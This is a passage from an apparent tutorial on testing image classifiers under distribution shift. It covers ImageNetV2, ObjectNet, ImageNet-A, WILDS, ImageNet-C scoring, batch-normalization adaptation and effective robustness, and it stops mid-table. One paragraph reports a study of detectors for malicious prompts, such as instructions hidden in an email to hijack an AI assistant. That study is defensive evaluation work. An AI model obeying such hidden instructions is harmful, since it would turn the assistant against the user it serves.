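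$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 71% of the mixture is the intended distribution and the other 29% is the unfiltered candidates. With forty workers, the intended share rises to 91%, and adding more reduces the bias further but never removes it.

To measure the bias in the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder to confirm. Reweighting the ImageNetV2 images to match the originals on these new frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 ratings per image still leave some noise, they also tried two corrections. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one measurement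 at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

The direction of this bias is well supported. When Engstrom and colleagues reanalyzed the original raw data and matched images using five workers instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts. The exact figure of 3.6 is less certain because it depends on the curves they chose to fit. Their workers, who passed stricter screening, also picked the original images more often than the earlier workers had (85% against 71%).

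Some of the remaining drop may also be bias, because the original images have in effect passed two rounds of human judgement, one when the ImageNet team collected them and one in the repeat, while the new images have passed only one. After the correction, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original images comes with 1.01 points on the new ones, with a margin of error of 0.09. There is therefore no longer evidence that newer models lose less accuracy than older ones, and still no sign that they have overfitted.

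Models still score lower on ImageNetV2, but much of the drop comes from images whose labels people confirm less readily, rather than from failures on equally easy images. Anyone who repeats a collection can reduce this problem by having one group of annotators select the images and a new group check that the old and new sets match.

### Controlling the scene

People choose which photographs to share on Flickr, so the chairs in them are usually upright and in front of a typical background. A classifier can learn to rely on such patterns. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed many of them by paying people to take new photographs according to instructions.

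A phone app offered workers a choice of household objects. After a worker picked one, the app specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and drew a box on the screen to show how to line the object up. Workers saw no example photographs, since examples might have steered them towards typical-looking objects. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object. At about a minute and a half per object and $10 an hour, the photography cost roughly $24,000 in wages.

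ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, Barbu and colleagues found that six well-known networks were 40 to 45 points less accurate than on ImageNet's images. Because the team recorded the room, angle and rotation they had requested for each image, they could examine what made an image hard to classify. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and viewpoints. ImageNetV2 has no comparable record, so its users have to guess what makes its images harder.

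Barbu and colleagues also tried to keep ObjectNet out of training data. Its licence forbids using the images to update a model's parameters. Every published image has a red border one pixel wide, so anyone who finds one in a training set can tell it came from ObjectNet. Testers must remove the border before running a model.

The main criticism, made by Borji (2020) in *ObjectNet Dataset*, is that a network may name an object that is in the picture but isn't the labelled one. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs include other things. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than on the full images. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

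That gain overstates how much of the published drop was due to clutter. Borji's accuracies on full images were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had reported, possibly because the two teams prepared the images differently. Compared with the published figures, cropping to the boxes raised accuracy by only about 10 to 15 points. Cropping also makes the object larger in the frame, so the experiment can't separate the effects of clutter and size. Borji (2021) still concluded in a fuller version of the work, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, that networks do far worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

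Wrong labels are a smaller part of the criticism. Borji noticed some while drawing the boxes, including objects labeled "pillow" and "skirt" that seemed to be something else. Other classes are easy to confuse, such as envelopes and letters, or bath towels and hand towels. Borji did not count the errors, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

ObjectNet's scope is also narrow because its objects had to be safe to handle, easy to move and common in homes. It can show that a classifier depends on familiar poses and settings, but it contains no animals, vehicles on a road or outdoor scenes.

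### Keeping what a model gets wrong

A designer can also collect many images and keep only those that an existing model misclassifies. This is called adversarial filtering, although nobody alters the images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019).

They first chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than minor, such as confusing two similar breeds of terrier. They then downloaded images for these classes from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users identify photographs of wildlife. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each image. The team deleted an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

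Some mistakes were much more common than others, so the shortlist included each one, such as labelling a Persian cat as a lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes selected clear images that showed only one class.

The dragonfly class shows how selective this process is. The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated mistakes reduced these to 1,452, from which the students picked 80. The full set has 7,500 images.

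A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet images of the same classes. Other networks not used in the filtering also did badly, so the images are hard for more than just the two filter networks. Methods that alter the training images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to at most 7.3%. Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data raised it to 11.4%. Changes in network design helped more. The best result that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is 28.2%, from a vision transformer called DeiT-base. These scores date from 2021 or earlier.

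The filter affects how accuracy on ImageNet-A varies between models. Taori and colleagues plotted it against accuracy on standard images of the same 200 classes and found that the trend bends sharply at the ResNet-50. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on the standard images came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. On test sets made without such a filter, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but newer models close the gap slowly.

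A similar thing happened with Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. According to Taori and colleagues, the best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. Filtered images or questions may be hard mainly for models like the one that did the filtering.

A ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by design, so its score is a poor baseline, and a large improvement over it may partly come from a model making different mistakes rather than fewer. The scores also don't measure how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. For example, a ResNet-50's 2% accuracy on 80 dragonflies picked from more than 81,000 does not mean that it misses 98% of dragonflies. ImageNet-A is better suited to finding and studying mistakes that several models share.

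### Changing the style

The ImageNet team told its annotators to avoid drawings and paintings, so such pictures are a large shift for a model trained only on ImageNet. They also test whether a model can recognise an object from its shape without its usual colours and textures.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and embroidery. ImageNet-Sketch contains only black-and-white sketches but covers all 1,000 classes, with about 50 images of each. Its designers searched the web for sketches of each class and removed unsuitable results by hand. For classes with too few left, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some of the images are not independent.

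Taori and colleagues found that models trained on extra data did best on both sets, relative to their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among models without extra data, the most accurate on ImageNet-R scored 57.8% and was trained with AdvProp, which adds adversarially altered images to the training data. Another network, trained to resist attacks, scored 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart.

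Training against attacks did not help on ImageNet-A, where Hendrycks and colleagues measured 1.68% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained this way and 2.17% for an ordinary one. Both test sets contain unaltered images from 200 ImageNet classes, but different training methods improve accuracy on each, so a gain on one does not show a gain on natural shifts in general.

Style-based test sets have a typical fault, which is that sketches and paintings may not be a shift for a model trained on images from across the web. Average accuracy on ImageNet-R also combines results on very different styles. A plush toy has the texture and lighting of a real photograph, while a cartoon has neither, so a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

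### Holding out a source, place or time

Sometimes the shift already exists within a dataset. If the records show where and when each image was made, a researcher can train on some hospitals, cameras or years and test on others.

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2020, includes naturally shifted images from real applications. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, tests whether models can detect tumours in small patches from images of lymph-node tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another. Scores on this dataset also vary a good deal between training runs. A second dataset has photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes, and tests models on photographs from cameras in new locations. A third has satellite images of buildings and land use, with earlier years for training and later years for testing.

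For the satellite images, WILDS scores a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g(f)$$

Here $g$ is a region and $\text{acc}_g(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on test images from it. Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in a region with few images. In the WILDS results, a model with ordinary training correctly classified about half of the later images overall, but only about a third of those from Africa. Worst-group scores need large groups, because if several regions are equally hard and each has few images, the lowest score will partly reflect chance.

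Collecting naturally shifted test images comes closest to testing whether a system will work at a new site, which is what many users want to know. But many things change at once. A new hospital may have different scanners, tissue stains and patients, and the test can't show which of them caused a drop in accuracy. Camelyon17 also has only one test hospital, so its scores give little idea of how much accuracy would vary across hospitals.

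One way to use more of the data is to hold out each source in turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI assistant. The data are text, but the method would work equally well for images. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, and merged two closely related ones for this test, leaving 17. In each round, Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using all the datasets but one, and tested them on the remaining dataset.

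Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with standard cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The likely reason is that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset was enough to get the label right. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, with up to 96.6% accuracy. Single-class datasets were only part of the problem, since the accuracy gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with both kinds of prompt. Several standard remedies, including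 reweighting the training examples, failed to close the gap.

Each round trains a new classifier, so the overall result describes a training method rather than a single fixed model. The overall AUC also compares scores from different classifiers, which may not use the same scale, and this could account for part of the gap. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this scale problem. For six datasets with their own official test sets, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower when the classifier was trained without any data from that dataset.

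### Matching the classes and checking the labels

Accuracy on clean and shifted images is comparable only if both sets cover the same classes. ImageNet-A has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Taori and colleagues compared it with standard test images from those same 200. For ObjectNet, they used the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. Comparing ObjectNet with all of ImageNet would mix the effect of the new photographs with the effect of different objects.

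The same class name can mean different things. Recht and colleagues found that workers often confused ImageNet's class "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails. Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", and groups of overlapping classes, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". Taori and colleagues tested models on a set of video frames whose 24 broad categories fitted ImageNet's classes poorly. Clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy less well on this set than on their others, and they thought the mismatch was a likely cause.

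Designers also need a rule for images that show several objects. For ImageNetV2, workers accepted an image if it contained the target object, whatever else it showed. For ImageNet-A, reviewers kept only images that showed a single class. If an image may contain other objects, the fairest approach is to list them all and accept any as an answer. Borji notes that this kind of scoring may favour a model that names the right objects but confuses where they are over one that locates objects more precisely but misses some.

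Checks on annotators are easy to add. Engstrom and colleagues accepted only workers with a good record on earlier tasks and put six images of other classes in every grid. They flagged a grid if the worker picked more than one of these, or fewer than six images in total. Dropping all the data from workers with many flagged grids made little difference to their results.

Designers should finish checking the labels before anyone runs a model on the images, as happened with ImageNetV2. Otherwise, they are likely to look hardest at the images that models get wrong. They would then remove labelling errors that count against the models but miss errors that count in the models' favour.

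### Choosing a method to fit the claim

| Claim about a classifier | Suitable test images | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It works on new photographs of the usual kind | A repeat of the original collection, such as ImageNetV2 | Use fresh annotators to confirm that the new images are equally easy to identify |
| It does not depend on familiar poses and backgrounds | Photographs taken to instructions, such as ObjectNet | Check whether clutter or object size explains the drop |
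| It avoids mistakes that earlier models share | Images that an earlier model got wrong, such as ImageNet-A | Do not use the filter model as a baseline, or read the score as a failure rate |
| It recognises objects in unfamiliar styles | Renditions, such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Find out whether the training data included such styles |
| It will work at a new site or in a later year | Held-out sites or years, as in WILDS | Hold out several, and report the worst result as well as the average |

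## Running the test and computing the scores

The tester has to hold everything constant except the shift, because small differences in procedure can change a score. RobustBench lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at 38.12% accuracy on ImageNet-C, whereas Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured 39.2%. The clean accuracies also differ slightly (76.52% and 76.1%), so these were probably two separately trained copies of the network. A one-point gap can reorder models with similar scores, so a benchmark report should name the exact model file as well as the architecture.

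### What the model may learn from

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich allow developers to train on the ImageNet training set and any other dataset. Developers may also crop and mirror the training images and add distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the test corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough, because other augmentations can produce similar-looking images. A report should therefore list every augmentation used in training.

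A benchmark report should also list all pre-training data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet's labeled images. They then trained it on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, leaving one style out for testing. Training only the final layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, and training the whole network gave 65.5%. The network's accuracy on the new style therefore came more from ImageNet than from the Office-Home training images. When they started from a network pre-trained on images without labels, training the whole network worked better, with 57.3% accuracy against 43.4% for training only the final layer.

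### Choosing a version of the model

Developers usually save several checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and try several training settings. If they keep the version with the highest accuracy on the shifted data, the final score will be too high, even though the model never changes during the test.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to choose:

- Use a validation set from the same sources as the training data.
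- Leave out each training source in turn, choose the settings that work best on the omitted sources, and retrain on all of them.
- Use a validation set from the test distribution, which they call oracle selection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and ask researchers who use it to label their results as such. When they used it themselves, they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the oracle data and considered only the last checkpoint of each training run. Another option is to tune on ImageNet-C's four validation corruptions, as Schneider and colleagues did.

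Yu and colleagues measured how much oracle selection, which means choosing a model using the test data, can raise scores. On photographs from three unseen settings (grass, outdoors and water), choosing a separate model for each setting raised average accuracy from 74.28% to 75.54%, a gain of 1.26 points. Choosing one model for all three reduced the gain to 0.72 points. Testing each model on several shifts therefore reduces the inflation from oracle selection but doesn't remove it.

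Papers often don't explain how developers should use such scores. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) surveys 74 papers that measure an additional requirement, such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the score, but 59 of the 74 give no recommendation on its use in development.

A claim about a training *method* also requires more than one trained model, because a method can score best through a lucky search over settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their entire study three times with new random settings, starting weights and data splits.

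### Preparing the images

The clean and shifted images should have the same size and framing when they enter the model. Schneider and colleagues resized the clean ImageNet photographs to 256×256 pixels and kept the central 224×224. They skipped this step for the standard ImageNet-C files, which are already cropped. If a tester resizes and crops these files again, the model receives an enlarged view of only about 77% of each picture's area, and the score reflects the zoom as well as the corruption. Networks that take larger inputs need the larger edition of ImageNet-C that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply.

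File compression may also introduce error. A tester can download the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, or corrupt the photographs in memory and pass them straight to the model. Ford and colleagues reported lower accuracy on the saved files. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) wrote that this finding was overstated because Ford's team had accidentally used 299×299 images, and that the real difference is small.

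Taori and colleagues scored models on 18 kinds of corruption twice, once with compressed images and once with images corrupted in memory. But they wrote new code for the in-memory versions, so a gap between the two scores may come from the code as well as from compression. For ImageNetV2, they used copies saved with JPEG settings similar to those of the original photographs. Testers should use the same version for every model they compare.

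### How many images to use

If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent images, the 95% confidence interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side of the measured accuracy. The interval is widest when $p$ is 0.5. It is then about 1.0 percentage point either way for 10,000 images, 1.4 points for 5,000 and 0.4 points for the full 50,000.

Researchers often test on a subset of the images to save computation. Dodge and Karam, for example, used 10,000 images, choosing ten at random from each class. Taori and colleagues ran most of their adversarial attacks on a tenth of the data, balanced by class, and showed wider error bars for those results.

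When two models are tested on the same images, the difference between their accuracies can be estimated more precisely than these intervals suggest. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, only model A is right on 600 and only model B is right on 400. A leads by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 points either way. If each model were tested on a separate set of 10,000 images and both accuracies were near 60%, the interval would be about 1.4 points either way.

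The 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C are corrupted versions of the same 50,000 photographs, so a tester who treats them all as independent will calculate a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Batch normalization and the fixed-model condition

Some networks can change their behaviour during a test without any retraining. The usual cause is batch normalization, a step that rescales the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next:

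$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $z$ is an activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of activations of that type, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. After training, developers normally freeze both at values that represent the whole training set.

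Corrupted images can produce activations with a different mean and variance, so the frozen values no longer fit. A tester can recompute them from a batch of corrupted images. This requires no labels and doesn't change the learned weights, but it breaks the fixed-model condition because the label for one photograph can then depend on the others in its batch. A tester can also do this by accident in the machine-learning library PyTorch, where a network left in training mode recomputes these statistics for every batch.

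Schneider and colleagues studied the effect of doing it deliberately. They combined the old and new values as a weighted average:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

They treated the variance the same way. $n$ is the number of corrupted images in the batch, and $N$ sets how much weight the training values get. They scored models by mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved from 76.7 to 65.0 with batches of eight images. When it could use all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity, its mCE fell to 62.2 and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard networks improved, typically by around ten points of mCE.

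Using even a single image reduced the ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. In that version, the label depends only on the image and the stored training values, so the same photograph always gets the same label. A tester can reasonably treat this as a fixed classifier with an extra processing step, but should list it separately from the ordinary network.

Two other papers found similar gains. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) reported an mCE of 60.28 without extra augmentation. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that about 32 images were enough for a large improvement.

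Schneider and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in "many (but not all)" applications. In the standard test, the model classifies each image as if it were the first with that corruption. In practice, a medical scanner may produce the same artefact in every image, and a car's camera records sand in frame after frame during a sandstorm. They want researchers to report scores for models adapted to the corruption alongside the usual scores.

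However, a deployed system may meet a given corruption only once. A service that labels photographs from many users might receive a blurred picture, then a dark one, then a noisy one, with no common statistics to learn from. Schneider and colleagues' own control experiment supports this objection. When they shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two versions of the network without batch normalization had errors of about 57% on the shuffled images.

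One NeurIPS reviewer also objected that the method seemed to solve a problem specific to ImageNet-C. It did not help on ImageNetV2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. The team responded with new results on artistic renditions, where adaptation reduced the ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%. The reviewer raised the paper's rating but still doubted that these were the most common or important shifts in practice. The gain also disappeared for networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The largest of them got slightly worse with adaptation, its mCE rising from 45.7 to 47.3.

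*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares more than 20 adaptation methods on one version of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Without adaptation, the model scored 25.5% on ImageNet-C. The best method, which adjusts the network's normalization layers, raised this to 35.0%. On four natural shifts, however, the same method raised average accuracy only from 57.2% to 57.9%.

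Adaptation can also greatly reduce accuracy. Two of the methods scored below 5% on ImageNet-C. A third method normally resets the model after each image. Without the resets, errors built up and accuracy eventually fell to about 3%.

Adapted and unadapted scores therefore measure different things, and ranking them together is misleading. For example, without adaptation, AugMix had a higher (worse) mCE than a network trained with both ANT and stylized images (65.3 against 60.7), but with adaptation it had a lower one (51.0 against 53.6). Anyone reporting an adapted score should state the batch size and whether all the images in a batch had the same corruption.

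### Corruption error and mCE

Running a fixed model on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them in two steps. First, they compute a corruption error (CE) for each type of corruption by adding up the model's errors at the five severities and dividing by AlexNet's:

$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

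$E_{s,c}$ is the model's top-1 error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for $c$ is the sum of $E_{s,c}$ over all severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. This division is meant to make corruptions of unequal difficulty more comparable. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

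An mCE is a ratio, not the percentage of images a model mislabels. For example, the ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7 mislabels about 61% of the corrupted images.

The relative corruption error uses the rise in error above the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

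The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

The two scores can differ widely. If a model's average error in fog is 60% and AlexNet's is 80%, the model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, and it looks clearly better. But if their clean errors are 23.9% and 43.5%, fog has added 36.1 points to the model's error and 36.5 points to AlexNet's, which gives a relative corruption error of about 99%. The model's lower error in fog is mainly due to its lower error on clean images.

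Hendrycks and Dietterich published these values for ResNet-50:

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
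| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

The 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7 because Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged the values before rounding them. The relative corruption errors average 105.0.

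A model's relative corruption error can change a lot with a small change in its error when AlexNet's rise in error is small. Brightness adds only 13 points to AlexNet's error, so one extra point of error in another model raises that score by 7.7. For impulse noise, which adds 48.8 points, the same change raises it by only 2.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used both measures to ask whether better classifiers had also become more robust. These are some of their results:

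| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

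Relative mCE favours inaccurate models, because their error has less room to rise. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. A program that gives every image the same label is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is 0, which looks perfect, even though its mCE is about 129. A low relative mCE is therefore a good sign only if the ordinary mCE is also low.

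This ceiling doesn't fully explain the ResNet-50 result. ResNet-50 has its two worst relative scores on elastic distortion and JPEG compression, yet AlexNet's error on those corruptions is 65% or less, well below the maximum.

The newer networks in the table improved on both mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121, which reuses the outputs of earlier layers more heavily than a ResNet does, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE and relative mCE, so better clean accuracy cannot account for its advantage. Effective robustness, a later measure, corrects for clean accuracy by using a trend fitted to many models instead of subtracting the clean error.

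### ImageNet-P and flip rates

ImageNet-P is the companion set for testing whether a model's answers stay stable. Each sequence starts from an ImageNet validation photograph and has more than 30 frames. There are ten types of change: two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways movement, rotation, tilt and scaling.

In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the previous one. In a sideways-movement sequence, for example, the picture moves one pixel per frame. In sequences for the two noise types, each frame instead adds a small amount of noise to the original photograph.

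The flip probability is the chance that the model's top label changes from one frame to the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, it is

$$\text{FP} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of times the label changes between neighbouring frames of sequence $i$, and each sequence has $n-1$ pairs of neighbours. For noise sequences, $k_i$ is instead the number of noisy frames whose label differs from the clean first frame's.

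As an image gradually changed size, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6%, meaning its predicted label changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. Over 30 steps, that is between four and five label changes on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide this probability by AlexNet's, which was 23.5% for scaling, to get a *flip rate* of 66%. The mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbation types, and lower is better.

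Flip rates measure consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong label to every frame gets a perfect score. They can also rank models differently from mCE. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how much the model's five most probable labels change order or drop out of the list. A change that improves the flip rate can worsen this measure. For example, adding batch normalization to VGG-19 lowered its mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1 but raised the top-five measure from 78.6 to 80.5.

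### Choosing how to combine the results

The simplest summary of a corruption benchmark is the unweighted average error over all conditions. The mean corruption error (mCE) instead divides the error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, which gives more weight to corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. AlexNet's error is much lower under brightness than under impulse noise, so one extra point of error under brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point under impulse noise.

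An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Error under noise (%) | Error under brightness (%) | Average error (%) | Average CE | Worst error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90 | 50 | 70 | 100.0 | 90 |
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 | 73.3 | 60 |
| Model B | 72 | 30 | 51 | 70.0 | 72 |

Model B has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than model A despite its higher average error, because it does better on images that the reference model classifies with few errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any model can serve as the reference, even one that is always wrong. With that reference, the mCE equals the average error, so model A would have the better score. The reference must therefore stay the same across a comparison, and a close result may depend on which one the designers picked.

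Subtracting clean error can also reverse a ranking. VGG-19 with batch normalization has a lower mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6 against 84.7) but a higher relative mCE (111.1 against 103.9). It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its error rises more from clean images to corrupted ones.

Averages suit a user who expects a mixture of conditions. The worst corruption matters more if failure in any one condition would be unacceptable, but which corruption is worst depends on the measure. ResNet-50's error is highest under impulse noise, at about 77%, while its corruption error is highest for frosted-glass blur and its relative corruption error is highest for elastic distortion. Plain error is the relevant measure for a user who needs to know how often the system will fail. The other two are more useful for finding where a network is unusually weak compared with AlexNet.

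WILDS computes worst-group accuracy over regions of the world. A tester could compute it over other groups of images, such as the corruption families or classes like pedestrians and cyclists.

For video, Taori and colleagues use a worst-case score, which counts the model as wrong if it mislabels a frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. If a model were right on 95% of frames and its mistakes were independent, it would pass about 34% of groups of 21 frames. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same difficult clips, so the actual pass rate should be higher.

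Readers can calculate any of the corruption averages if the tester publishes the clean error and all 75 corrupted errors. Worst-group and worst-frame scores need more detail, so the tester should also save the model's prediction for every image.

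## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first model more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

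A user who only wants the best labels for shifted images should still pick the second model. The distinction between robustness and ordinary accuracy matters to someone who wants to know whether a training method protects against the shift or just produces a better classifier.

### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing the two drops is not enough, because the usual size of the drop depends on a model's clean accuracy. For ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet collection, Recht and colleagues found that ordinary models lie close to a straight line:

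$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

The line predicts that a model at 60% on the old images will reach 46.4% on the new ones, a drop of 13.6 points. A model at 80% should reach 68.6%, a drop of 11.4 points. The more accurate model loses less even though nobody has done anything to make it robust.

Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with what the trend predicts for its clean accuracy. They call the difference *effective robustness*:

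$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

$\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the clean accuracy of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its shifted accuracy, and the baseline $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected at a given clean accuracy. If a model scores 80% on the old images, its expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 68.6%, so an actual accuracy of 70% would give it an effective robustness of 1.4 points. If the two imaginary models had been tested on ImageNetV2, the first would have an effective robustness of 6.4 points and the second −3.7 points.

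A high effective robustness doesn't make a method useful, because the method may have lowered both accuracies. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, *relative robustness*, for a model $f'$ that someone has made from $f$ by applying a robustness method:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

The following invented examples all start from an ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy and 68.6% on ImageNetV2:

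| Change to the model | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
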